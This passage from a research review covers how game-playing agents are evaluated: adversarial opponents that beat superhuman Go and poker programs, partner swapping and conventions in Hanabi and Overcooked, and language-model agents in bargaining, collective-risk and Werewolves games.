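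Researchers still use the method. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) applies it to new poker agents, with the same wait until the last two rounds. Searching for a serious weakness took about 12 processor-hours for each version of an agent, while measuring average performance against one strong opponent, Slumbot, took about 120 for a set of matches.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

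The poker programs were not yet clearly better than the best human players, so their weaknesses might have reflected a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the opponent could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position.

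KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is well above the best human players, but the trained opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

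Yet this opponent loses to amateurs. The results form a cycle in which the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the opponent. In an ordinary round robin against people, the opponent would finish near the bottom and KataGo near the top, and their average scores would give no indication that the opponent beats KataGo.

The spinning-top studies could not rule out such a case, because an unsampled weak player can still complete a cycle with one of the strongest.

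An earlier opponent had beaten KataGo with a different strategy. Wang and colleagues added one fixed rule to KataGo, and that opponent then lost all 1,000 of its games, so they trained the new one against the version with the rule. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including positions from the new attack in its training. The attack soon stopped working, but after further training the opponent won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 steps.

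Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they ran nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. They trained new opponents against each defended program.

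| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

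The defences helped, but none came close to removing the weakness. Against the undefended KataGo, the original opponent still won 82% of 50 games at a million steps, so win rates of 42% and 56% at 65,536 steps are improvements. The defences also made attacks harder. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of its games against that defender at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096 steps.

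Defending against an attacker that no longer learns was much easier. Each defender in the nine-round contest quickly learned to win more than 95% of the time at 256 steps against the attacker it trained against, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Developers can train against a published attacker as they can against any other known opponent, so a tester who keeps reusing it will soon see near-perfect results that do not carry over to the next attacker.

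Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may cause the weakness, since it appeared with both types of network. This would fit Manheim's warning that an agent's copies share its mistakes.

### Language models as targets

More recent searches have targeted language models, mostly in much simpler games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current models in a version of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one variant, the matching player gets 8 units for a match on the first option, 2 for a match on the second and 1 for a mismatch. The mismatching player gets 2 units for a mismatch and 1 for a match.

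In equilibrium, the matching player picks each option half the time. With reasoning turned on, the models picked the first option between 95% and 99.7% of the time, much as people do in the same game. An opponent who expects this can always choose the second option. If the model always picks the first, the opponent then earns 2 units instead of its equilibrium 1.5, and the model earns 1 instead of 1.875. The game is not zero-sum, so the opponent's gain doesn't equal the model's loss, but it is the same kind of weakness.

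Foster then gave the models a random number generator. To measure what an opponent could gain, he chose the best fixed reply using half of a model's answers and scored it on the other half, so that chance patterns would not be counted as weaknesses. Across all versions of the game, opponents still gained between 4% and 14% over their equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5. Their gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haiku used the generator in nearly every decision, while Gemma used it in only 7% of the decisions where the equilibrium was harder to work out.

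Predictability may partly be a side effect of the training that turns models into assistants. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared models before and after this training. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, every assistant model became more predictable in some rounds than the original models ever did.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the Go experiments because it trained an opponent against a fixed model. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters to play a bargaining game against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, and a similar test against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both targets ran with low reasoning effort, so the tests may overstate how exploitable they are at full effort. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment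 resisted the same attack. They played rather like Tit for Tat, and the attacker did best by cooperating with them.

If a model keeps learning from its games, an opponent can also exploit that learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that an opponent could steer what a language-model agent learned to the opponent's own advantage. The experiment used one small model and games with two choices per player.

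### Thousands of people looking for a weakness

A developer can also invite the public to look for an opponent that beats a system, instead of training one. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that controls a team of five in the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that winning such a match doesn't show that a system can handle everything human players might try. A few days after the match, OpenAI opened the system to the public to see whether anyone could beat it consistently with unusual play.

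Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team abandoned the game, often because it was losing. Excluding all abandoned games leaves 42 losses in 4,117 games, a win rate of 99.0%.

The overall win rate is an average, so a tester who wants to learn about exploitability has to look at the most successful teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team accounted for 10 of the 42 human wins, and only three other teams won three games in a row. If every game had carried the same 0.6% chance of a human win, even one such run would have been very unlikely among 7,257 games. Those teams therefore either found something that worked repeatedly or were much better than the rest, and a tester cannot tell which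 from the win counts alone.

Public play draws on a wide range of ideas, and the opponents are real users rather than products of a search. But teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so most had little chance to test and refine an idea. The game was also restricted to 17 of its 117 playable characters. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained an opponent to do so. A lack of successful challengers is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no serious weakness.

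### Whether such an opponent will appear

The main objection to these searches is that they may find opponents an agent will never meet. Local best response reads a poker program's exact probabilities for every possible hand, which no ordinary opponent can do. The Go attackers trained against a copy of their target using a lot of computing power. If opponents in deployment have no such access, a developer who focuses on reducing exploitability may lower the agent's score against ordinary opponents to gain protection it doesn't need.

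The rock-paper-scissors benchmark shows how large this cost can be. Lanctot and colleagues trained one agent with a method that aims for equilibrium play. It was fairly hard to exploit, but its population return was around zero, while Greenberg's was 288. Suppose that a perfect predictor, which beats Greenberg in all 1,000 rounds, makes up a share q of the population, and the 43 programs make up the rest. Greenberg then averages

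(1 − q) × 288 − q × 1,000.

An equilibrium player, which plays at random, averages zero, so Greenberg is a better choice unless perfect predictors make up more than about 22% of the population.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains poker agents to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play would. It reports their winnings as a fraction of the most any player could win from each opponent. *StratFormer* warns that an agent tuned to one kind of opponent can become highly exploitable if its assumptions about that opponent are wrong.

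The share q also depends on what people gain by looking for a weakness, as the exploiters of forgiving programs did in Axelrod's second tournament. Foster similarly argues that if many users delegate decisions to the same language model, an opponent who learns how the model behaves from one user may be able to profit from the others.

Once someone has discovered an attack, others can sometimes use it without special access. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the trained opponent's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The trained opponent was less successful against two other strong Go programs that it had not trained against, winning only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games.

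The amount of performance an agent gives up for protection also varies. When Wang and colleagues added their fixed rule to KataGo, the protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 search steps. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play but protected it completely against one attacker. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, an agent that trained against both the 43 programs and another learning agent had a return of 258 and a within-population exploitability of 11. The equilibrium-seeking agent had a much lower return and an exploitability between 20 and 40, so the agent with the higher return was also harder to exploit in that population.

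## Pairing agents with partners they did not train with

The Go and poker programs in the previous section lost to opponents that researchers had built to beat them. An agent can also fail with a partner that shares its goal and plays well, because the two learned different ways of working together. A tester can find this failure just by swapping partners, without searching for a weakness.

### Conventions

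Suppose two agents meet on a narrow path, and each steps to its own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and each scores 1 point. Otherwise they collide and score nothing.

| Score of each agent | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left | 1 | 0 |
| Steps right | 0 | 1 |

One developer trains two agents together, and they settle on left. Another developer's pair settles on right. Each pair scores 1 point every time it plays. If the developers swap one agent each, both new pairs score 0 every time.

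Stepping left is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if the partner shares it. Both conventions are equally good Nash equilibria. Further training in the original pairs wouldn't help, since both pairs already get the highest possible score.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play does less harm in two-player zero-sum games. An agent that plans for its opponent's best reply can only gain if the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When both players receive the same payoff, an agent that counts on its partner's best move can lose badly if the partner does something else. In the cooperative example, it expects 8 points and gets 1. (The argument assumes that the agent has actually found the best play, which KataGo had not.)

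### The cross-play matrix

A tester can measure how much agents depend on conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs, as in the joint-policy correlation test described earlier. The results form a cross-play matrix, a payoff table with one row and one column for each run. In the example below, two runs settled on left and two on right.

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
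|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are self-play scores, and the others come from swapped partners. Here the diagonal averages 1 and the rest average 4/12, or 0.33, so the gap is 0.67. Dividing the gap by the diagonal average gives the proportional loss that Lanctot and colleagues reported for laser tag.

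A tester can miss the problem with a small matrix. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, two runs will agree half the time, and the tester will see no gap. With five runs, the number used in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the chance that all agree is about 6%.

### Codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about the cards and try to play them in the right order, for a maximum team score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that agents could learn in self-play, in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. A partner that doesn't know the convention will take the hint to be about colour.

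*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed testing agents with unfamiliar teammates. The agent sees ten games that a held-out team played on its own, then takes one member's place for a single game. The tester runs 1,000 such trials and resets the agent's memory after each.

Early results depended on the type of agent. According to *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023), agents trained with ACHA failed when paired with ACHA agents from other runs, while separately trained Rainbow agents scored reasonably well together. But Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, found that self-play Rainbow agents cooperated poorly with simple rule-based programs. When they trained Rainbow agents with those programs instead, the agents did poorly in self-play. A small gap in the cross-play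 matrix is therefore weak evidence of how well agents will cooperate with partners of another type. The Hanabi competition has had separate tracks for self-play and mixed teams since 2018, according to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019).

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these failures to symmetries, meaning choices that are interchangeable under the rules of the game. The paper illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9.

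Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine levers and score 1 point. The nine are interchangeable, so agents from separate runs tend to choose different ones. If every run is equally likely to settle on any of them, two such agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents that always pull the tenth lever score 0.9 with each other, whichever run they came from, but a ranking by self-play score would put them last.

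Other-play, a method from Hu and colleagues, randomly relabels the game for each agent during training. An agent can't rely on "lever 3" because its partner's lever 3 is a different lever, so only the lever with the 0.9 reward works reliably. The five colours in Hanabi are also interchangeable, so a code based on "blue" stops working.

This leaves conventions that don't depend on a known symmetry. For example, one other-play agent in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* nearly always signals a playable card by hinting at its rank. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduces a method that discourages conventions more generally and compares it with other-play in three-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores in mixed games with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players.

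| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Other-play leads by 3.5 points in self-play but trails by 3.1 in cross-play. Off-belief learning almost eliminates the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but its agents still lose more than 7 points when they play with Clone Bot. Some of that loss may come from Clone Bot's own mistakes. Even so, a drop this large is a reason not to treat cross-play between runs of one method as a substitute for tests with people.

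Team scores can also fail to show which agents people prefer as partners. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) paired people with an other-play agent and a rule-based program without telling them which was which. The team scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. A developer who looks only at scores may therefore deploy an agent that people avoid when they can choose their partners.

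### Overcooked with models of people and with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a dish for 20 points. The game has five kitchen layouts, including some that are cramped and some that force the players to divide the work.

They recorded about 16 games between people in each layout, split the recordings in half, and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other for testing. They then compared agents trained in self-play, in a small population of other agents, or with the first human model.

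The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the test model, they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play, while the agents trained with the human model did much better.

A drop like this could simply mean that the test partner plays badly. To check, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test partner to estimate the best score possible with it. This agent scored lower than self-play pairs did, so the partner's limitations explain part of the drop. With the same partner, the self-play agents scored well below this agent, and that difference measures how poorly they fitted the partner.

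Next, 60 people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both other types. They led in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other agent types in the other two layouts. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooperating. With all games included, the lead over self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

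The effect was weaker with people than with the model, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave way. The imitation model couldn't learn to give way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by such models with games played by people in three of the layouts and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play.

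### One against six in Diplomacy

Conventions can also matter in games that are partly competitive. Diplomacy has seven players, so a tester comparing agents A and B can put one A at a table with six Bs, or one B at a table with six As. If the scoring rule divides one point among the seven players and they all play equally well, each averages 1/7, or 14.3%.

If A is simply stronger, it should score above 14.3% when it is the only agent of its type, and B should score below 14.3% when it is the only B. If both score below 14.3% in these tests, each does better among its own kind, and a tester who runs only one of the tests will wrongly conclude that the lone agent is weaker.

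*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2021) used this design with an agent trained without human games. Its play was incompatible with that of agents whose training started from human games, so the comparison depended on which type was alone at the table. This did not require either type to target the other.

### Training with a variety of partners

The usual proposal for closing the gap is to train an agent with many different partners. The agent then learns to respond to whatever its partner does, and a new partner is more likely to resemble one it has trained with. This works only if the training partners behave differently from one another, and agents from separate self-play runs often do not.

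*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) trained five populations of four self-play agents for a game in which two players score by meeting at one of four landmarks. Each agent mostly went to a single landmark, and populations covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. In one population, all four agents chose the same landmark.

Chance would produce almost the same average. Four agents that each pick one of four landmarks at random cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.7 of them on average, and cover all four only 9% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that self-play favours particular landmarks. It does show that a few separate runs are an unreliable way to collect conventions, since even eight random choices would cover only 3.6 landmarks on average.

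In Overcooked, the populations showed less variety than the game required. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up about 80% of the self-play agents' recorded actions, and deliveries rounded to 0%. These agents had not learned to finish the task, so their population lacked skill as well as variety. Agents trained with such partners rarely had to fetch onions, and they almost never fetched them when paired with new partners.

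PopGen creates training partners with a language model, which writes descriptions of distinct behaviours, turns each one into a program, and revises the program until it behaves as described. Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with these programs and with four other populations, then tested all the agents with four new partners in each game. Each score in the table is an average over five runs.

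| Training partners | Meeting game, training partners | Meeting game, new partners | Overcooked, training partners | Overcooked, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 1.60 | 1.01 | 134 | 63 |
| Self-play agents and earlier versions of them (FCP) | 1.68 | 0.93 | 157 | 41 |
| Agents rewarded for acting differently from one another (MEP) | 1.32 | 1.45 | 126 | 34 |
| Agents trained to be incompatible with one another (CoMeDi) | 1.51 | 1.56 | 313 | 86 |
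| Programs from PopGen | 1.64 | 1.70 | 212 | 121 |

Anyone choosing by scores with training partners would pick FCP in the meeting game and CoMeDi in Overcooked. With new partners, FCP came last and CoMeDi lost 72% of its score. PopGen came first with new partners in both games, and in the two other games that Teiletche and colleagues tested. But results varied widely between runs, and PopGen's lead over CoMeDi in the meeting game and Overcooked is within that variation.

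PopGen's lead in Overcooked also depends on the mix of test partners.

| New partner in Overcooked | PopGen | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only fetches onions and fills the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Fills the pot and starts it, but never serves | 341 | 81 |
| Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |

PopGen's lead over CoMeDi comes entirely from the partner that fills and starts the pot, which makes up a quarter of the test population. With the other three partners, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47. CoMeDi would rank first if the fill-and-start partner made up less than about 14% of the population and the other three were equally common.

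### How test partners compare with training partners

Teiletche and colleagues wrote the test partners by hand, without a language model, and kept their descriptions out of PopGen's training process, so no test partner is a copy of a training partner. But both sets consist of programs with a recognisable role, such as only filling the pot, while the competing methods trained with neural-network partners. Some of PopGen's advantage may come from this similarity between its training and test partners. They acknowledge that they tested only with synthetic partners and that a human study is still necessary.

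Other studies make the test partners with the same procedure as the training partners and change only the random seeds. Hu and colleagues define the problem this way, assuming that the partners' designers also wanted agents that work with strangers. That assumption is reasonable when developers agree on a method in advance, but not when the partners are people or agents built for another purpose.

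Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained agents with 16 self-play partners that differed in style and skill, then tested them with three increasingly unfamiliar types of partner: a separate set made in the same way, a model of human play, and 24 people. The table gives each agent's score averaged over the five Overcooked layouts. IAD is the paper's own method, and HiPT is an earlier one that also chooses between several learned skills during play.

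| Agent | New partners made in the same way | Model of people | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAD | 107 | 90 | 95 |
| FCP | 80 | 69 | not tested |
| HiPT | 75 | 59 | 64 |

IAD led HiPT by 43% with partners made in the same way, by 51% with the human model and by 47% with people. It led in every layout with every type of partner. This is good evidence that tests with simulated partners can predict which agent will do better with people. However, people played with only two of the agents, both trained on the same partners, and the published averages for play with people include no measure of spread.

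Another response is to vary the surroundings instead of the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens, even in self-play, might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a game where two agents must go to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions handled new positions well, but their scores fell with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and partners.

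The agents trained with both kinds of variety also did best when they played Overcooked with 73 people, in two layouts they had not trained on. This is stronger evidence for diverse training than tests with other seeds could provide. But the agents' performance still depends on the training population, and Zhang and colleagues say that it is limited by the variety of partners and environments in training. Fixed sets of unfamiliar co-players, such as those in DeepMind's Melting Pot, at least give all developers the same test.

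### Mixed teams of language models

Language-model agents can talk to their partners, so they might be able to agree on a convention as they play. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three in ALEM, a survival game with exploration, crafting and combat. Some tasks require agents to act in the same step, and others require one agent to finish what another started. ALEM scores these coordination tasks and basic progress separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward.

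Teams made up of one model coordinated much better when they could communicate. On the hardest setting, a team of three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents scored 17.5% on coordination with messages and 5.3% without them.

Tessera and colleagues then tested six mixed teams in the same setting. They compared each team's score with an expected score, the average of what its three models scored when each played with two copies of itself. All six teams did worse than expected on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about a third of the expected score. Five of the six did better on basic tasks, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all six. The basic-task scores alone would therefore suggest that mixing models usually helps.

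Roles also affected scores. A team with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models in the other roles scored 5.0% on coordination. When the same models rotated roles and Gemini became the miner, the team scored 8.6%. The three models averaged 11.9% in teams made up of a single model.

Mismatched conventions are one possible explanation, but a weak teammate could also hold back the team on a task that requires everyone. If weak teammates were the only cause, a mixed team should still do about as well as a team made up entirely of copies of its weakest member. Three of the six mixed teams did worse than that, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. This comparison can't settle the question, because most of the teams played only ten games and the single-model teams' scores are uncertain by several points. Tessera and colleagues describe the mixed-team results as initial evidence.

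## Language-model agents in mixed groups

ALEM gives each team a single score, so its scores for mixed teams do not show whether one model did well at the expense of the others. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, each player has its own payoff, so the results show both how the group did and which member did best.

Four other studies varied the opponents or partners that language models met. All five studies used laboratory games, and none studied a model in a market or any other real use. They can show that a model's results depend on the group, but not how often this causes problems in deployment.

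### Five models in a collective-risk game

As before, six players start with 40 units each. If they don't put a total of 120 units into a shared pool over ten rounds (20 each if split equally), they face a known risk of losing whatever they have left. In each round, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units and then sees what the others contributed.

Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the risk. If every player contributes 20 units, the group reaches the target and each player keeps the remaining 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − risk) on average, which is 36 units at 10% risk, 20 at 50% and 4 at 90%. A group therefore does best to contribute nothing below 50% risk and exactly 120 units above it.

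Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, each from a different provider. First, six copies of the same model played together at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Games in which six copies reached the target | Average payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
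| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini and Grok agents reached the target every time, but Grok agents kept contributing after the pool was full and ended up with a quarter as much as Gemini agents. The other four models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, even when the target was not worth reaching. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the better strategy for a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

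Self-play cannot distinguish a model that responds to its partners from one that follows a fixed habit. To separate the two, the researchers placed one model with five scripted players. Each scripted player either always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4) or copied the group's recent average. Because the scripts were known, the researchers could find the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves.

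Contributing nothing is the best response both to partners who always contribute nothing, because one player cannot reach the target alone, and to partners who always contribute 4, because they reach it without help. No model consistently contributed nothing in these cases. The models played the exact best response in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share that most of the models contribute anyway.

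A model that hasn't been told its partners are scripted might sensibly contribute early on to encourage them. Huynh and colleagues therefore also counted the units each model contributed after the group had reached the target or could no longer reach it. In games with partners that always contributed 0 or 4, Claude, Gemini and GPT wasted about 1 such unit or less, Qwen 8 to 12, and Grok 11 to 16. The prompt did not show the pool's total, so some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors.

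### One model among five of another

The researchers then tested every pair of models in mixed groups of six, using every split from one and five to five and one. The table below shows the average payoff of a single agent at 90% risk when the other five agents all run the same model.

| Single agent | with five Claude | with five Gemini | with five GPT | with five Qwen | with five Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
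| Claude | 18.9 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 24.4 |
| Gemini | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT | 21.0 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen | 20.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| Grok | 14.8 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 |

Gemini does best of the five models when each plays with copies of itself, so a developer who tested only in self-play would choose it. When grouped with five Qwen agents, Gemini does worst and Grok does best. A Grok agent contributes enough extra to make up for what the Qwen agents hold back in the last round, but a Gemini agent does not.

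The reversal between Gemini and Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, even though most entries are based on only ten games. Across three risk levels, groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached the target in 25 of 30 games, while groups with a Gemini agent in place of the Grok agent never reached it.

This precision also makes a group of Gemini agents vulnerable to a single Qwen agent. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games at these risk levels, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. Groups of Claude or Grok agents with one Qwen agent never missed the target, because the Claude and Grok agents contributed more than they needed to. A tester who judged efficiency in self-play would count that extra contribution as waste.

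High scores can also depend on unusually generous partners. A single Grok agent in a group earned 30.6 because GPT contributed an average of 18.7 units in those groups, compared with only 10.5 in groups with five Grok agents.

### Why the lowest contributor beats its partners

All players in a group share the same pool and the same risk, so only their own contributions can make their payoffs differ. If x(i) is player i's total contribution, then

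payoff of i − payoff of j = c × (x(j) − x(i)),

where c is 1 if the group reaches the target and 1 − risk if it does not. Whoever contributes less therefore earns more than its partners, except when the group fails at 100% risk and everyone gets nothing.

Suppose five Gemini agents each contribute 20 units over the whole game, and a Qwen agent has contributed 18 with one round to go. If it contributes 2 more, the group reaches 120 and everyone keeps 20 units. If it contributes nothing, the group stops at 118. At 90% risk, each Gemini agent then expects 2 units and the Qwen agent expects 2.2. Skipping the last round lowers the Qwen agent's expected payoff by 17.8 units but puts it 0.2 ahead of each Gemini agent.

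Qwen played in mixed groups under 60 conditions, each a different combination of partner model, split and risk level. It earned significantly more than its partners in 40 of them and significantly less in one.

Grok shows the opposite pattern. In groups with five Qwen agents at 90% risk, the Grok agent averaged 8.8 units and its partners averaged 13.5, so it finished last in its group. But each of the other four models would have earned less in its place. Comparing an agent with its partners can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with its possible replacements.

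### Selection in populations of six and thirty

Huynh and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population in which agents copy successful models. At each step, a randomly chosen agent considers copying another, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−the other agent's score + its own score)).

In the simulation, new models enter so rarely that each one either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives. A model's long-run weight is the share of time it makes up the whole population.

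| Risk | Highest weight in a population of six | Highest weight in a population of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen, 89% | Qwen, 100% |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | Gemini, 100% |
| 90% | Qwen, 47% | Gemini, 100% |

In the population of six at 90% risk, choosing the higher earners produced groups that did much worse. Weighting each of the five models by its share of time gives a success rate of 47%, whereas picking one at random would give 76%. When copying was ten times as sensitive to payoffs, the success rate fell to 1%.

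The effect of population size is easiest to see when one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents at 90% risk. In a population of six, everyone is in the same group, and the Qwen agent averages 9.5 units while the Gemini agents average 9.2. In a population of thirty, the Qwen agent still plays with five Gemini agents and still averages 9.5. But each Gemini agent has only a 5/29 chance of being in its group, and otherwise plays with other Gemini agents and earns 20. A Gemini agent's average is therefore

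5/29 × 9.16 + 24/29 × 20 = 18.1.

The Qwen agent leads slightly in the small population but trails by more than 8 units in the large one. With just seven agents, the same calculation gives 11.0 units for Gemini and 9.5 for Qwen. In the simulations, Gemini became the favourite at seven agents when the risk was 90% and at eight when it was 50%.

The copying process adds to this effect because a newcomer in a larger population has to win many more copying steps to take over, so a steady disadvantage is much harder to overcome by luck. The calculation shows that group composition alone can reverse which model earns more, but it doesn't show how much of the final result is due to composition.

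A lone Gemini agent among 29 Qwen agents earns 2.0 units, while the Qwen agents earn about 2.2 each, so it has to spread by luck before it can gain an advantage. In the simulation it takes over about 7% of the time, roughly twice as often as a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

Which model wins depends on which others take part. Without Qwen, GPT wins in the population of six at all three risk levels. Without Gemini, GPT wins in the population of thirty at 50% and 90% risk. GPT also narrowly leads Qwen in the population of six at 50% and 90% risk when copying is only a tenth as sensitive to payoffs. Under the payoff formula, agents generally do better by contributing less than their partners, but Qwen's success is specific to these models and settings.

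### Werewolves against other models and against copies

Changing opponents can have a large effect in competitive games too. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten language models in 22 social games. One was Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify and vote out the few players who are secretly on the werewolf side.

GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. A self-play ranking of the ten models as werewolves would put GPT-5-mini last.

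GPT-5-mini played the werewolves in both tests but faced different villagers. Its own villagers are very good at finding werewolves, and in a related experiment they won 96% of their games against other models. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games in the tournament, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points on the Elo scale, and 37% against itself, which corresponds to a deficit of about 92. The 455-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much better GPT-5-mini's villagers are than those it met in the tournament, because it played only about 27 tournament games as the werewolves and 60 games against itself.

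A side's win rate also depends on how much the rules favour it. To separate this from skill, He and colleagues compared the models with players that moved at random.

- In Resistance, another hidden-role game, neither side has an advantage under random play, so differences between the sides come from the models. The hidden side won anywhere from 15% to 100% of self-play games, depending on the model.
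- In Chameleon, random play already favours the hidden player by 200 Elo points. The hidden side won at least 90% of self-play games with every model, which says more about the rules than about any model's ability to deceive.
- In Werewolves, eight of the ten models rated higher as werewolves than as villagers. After subtracting the advantage that werewolves have under random play, the average model was 23 points weaker as werewolves.

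A high werewolf win rate can come from the rules or from opponents that are poor at detecting werewolves, so it is not strong evidence of skill at deception.

The tournament's overall ratings changed much less with the choice of opponents. When He and colleagues calculated each model's rating separately against the strongest three, middle four and weakest three models, it changed by only 8 points on average, while the ten ratings spanned 200 points. A rating accounts for each opponent's strength, unlike a raw win rate. So a new mix of these ten models would change their win rates but probably wouldn't change their overall order much.

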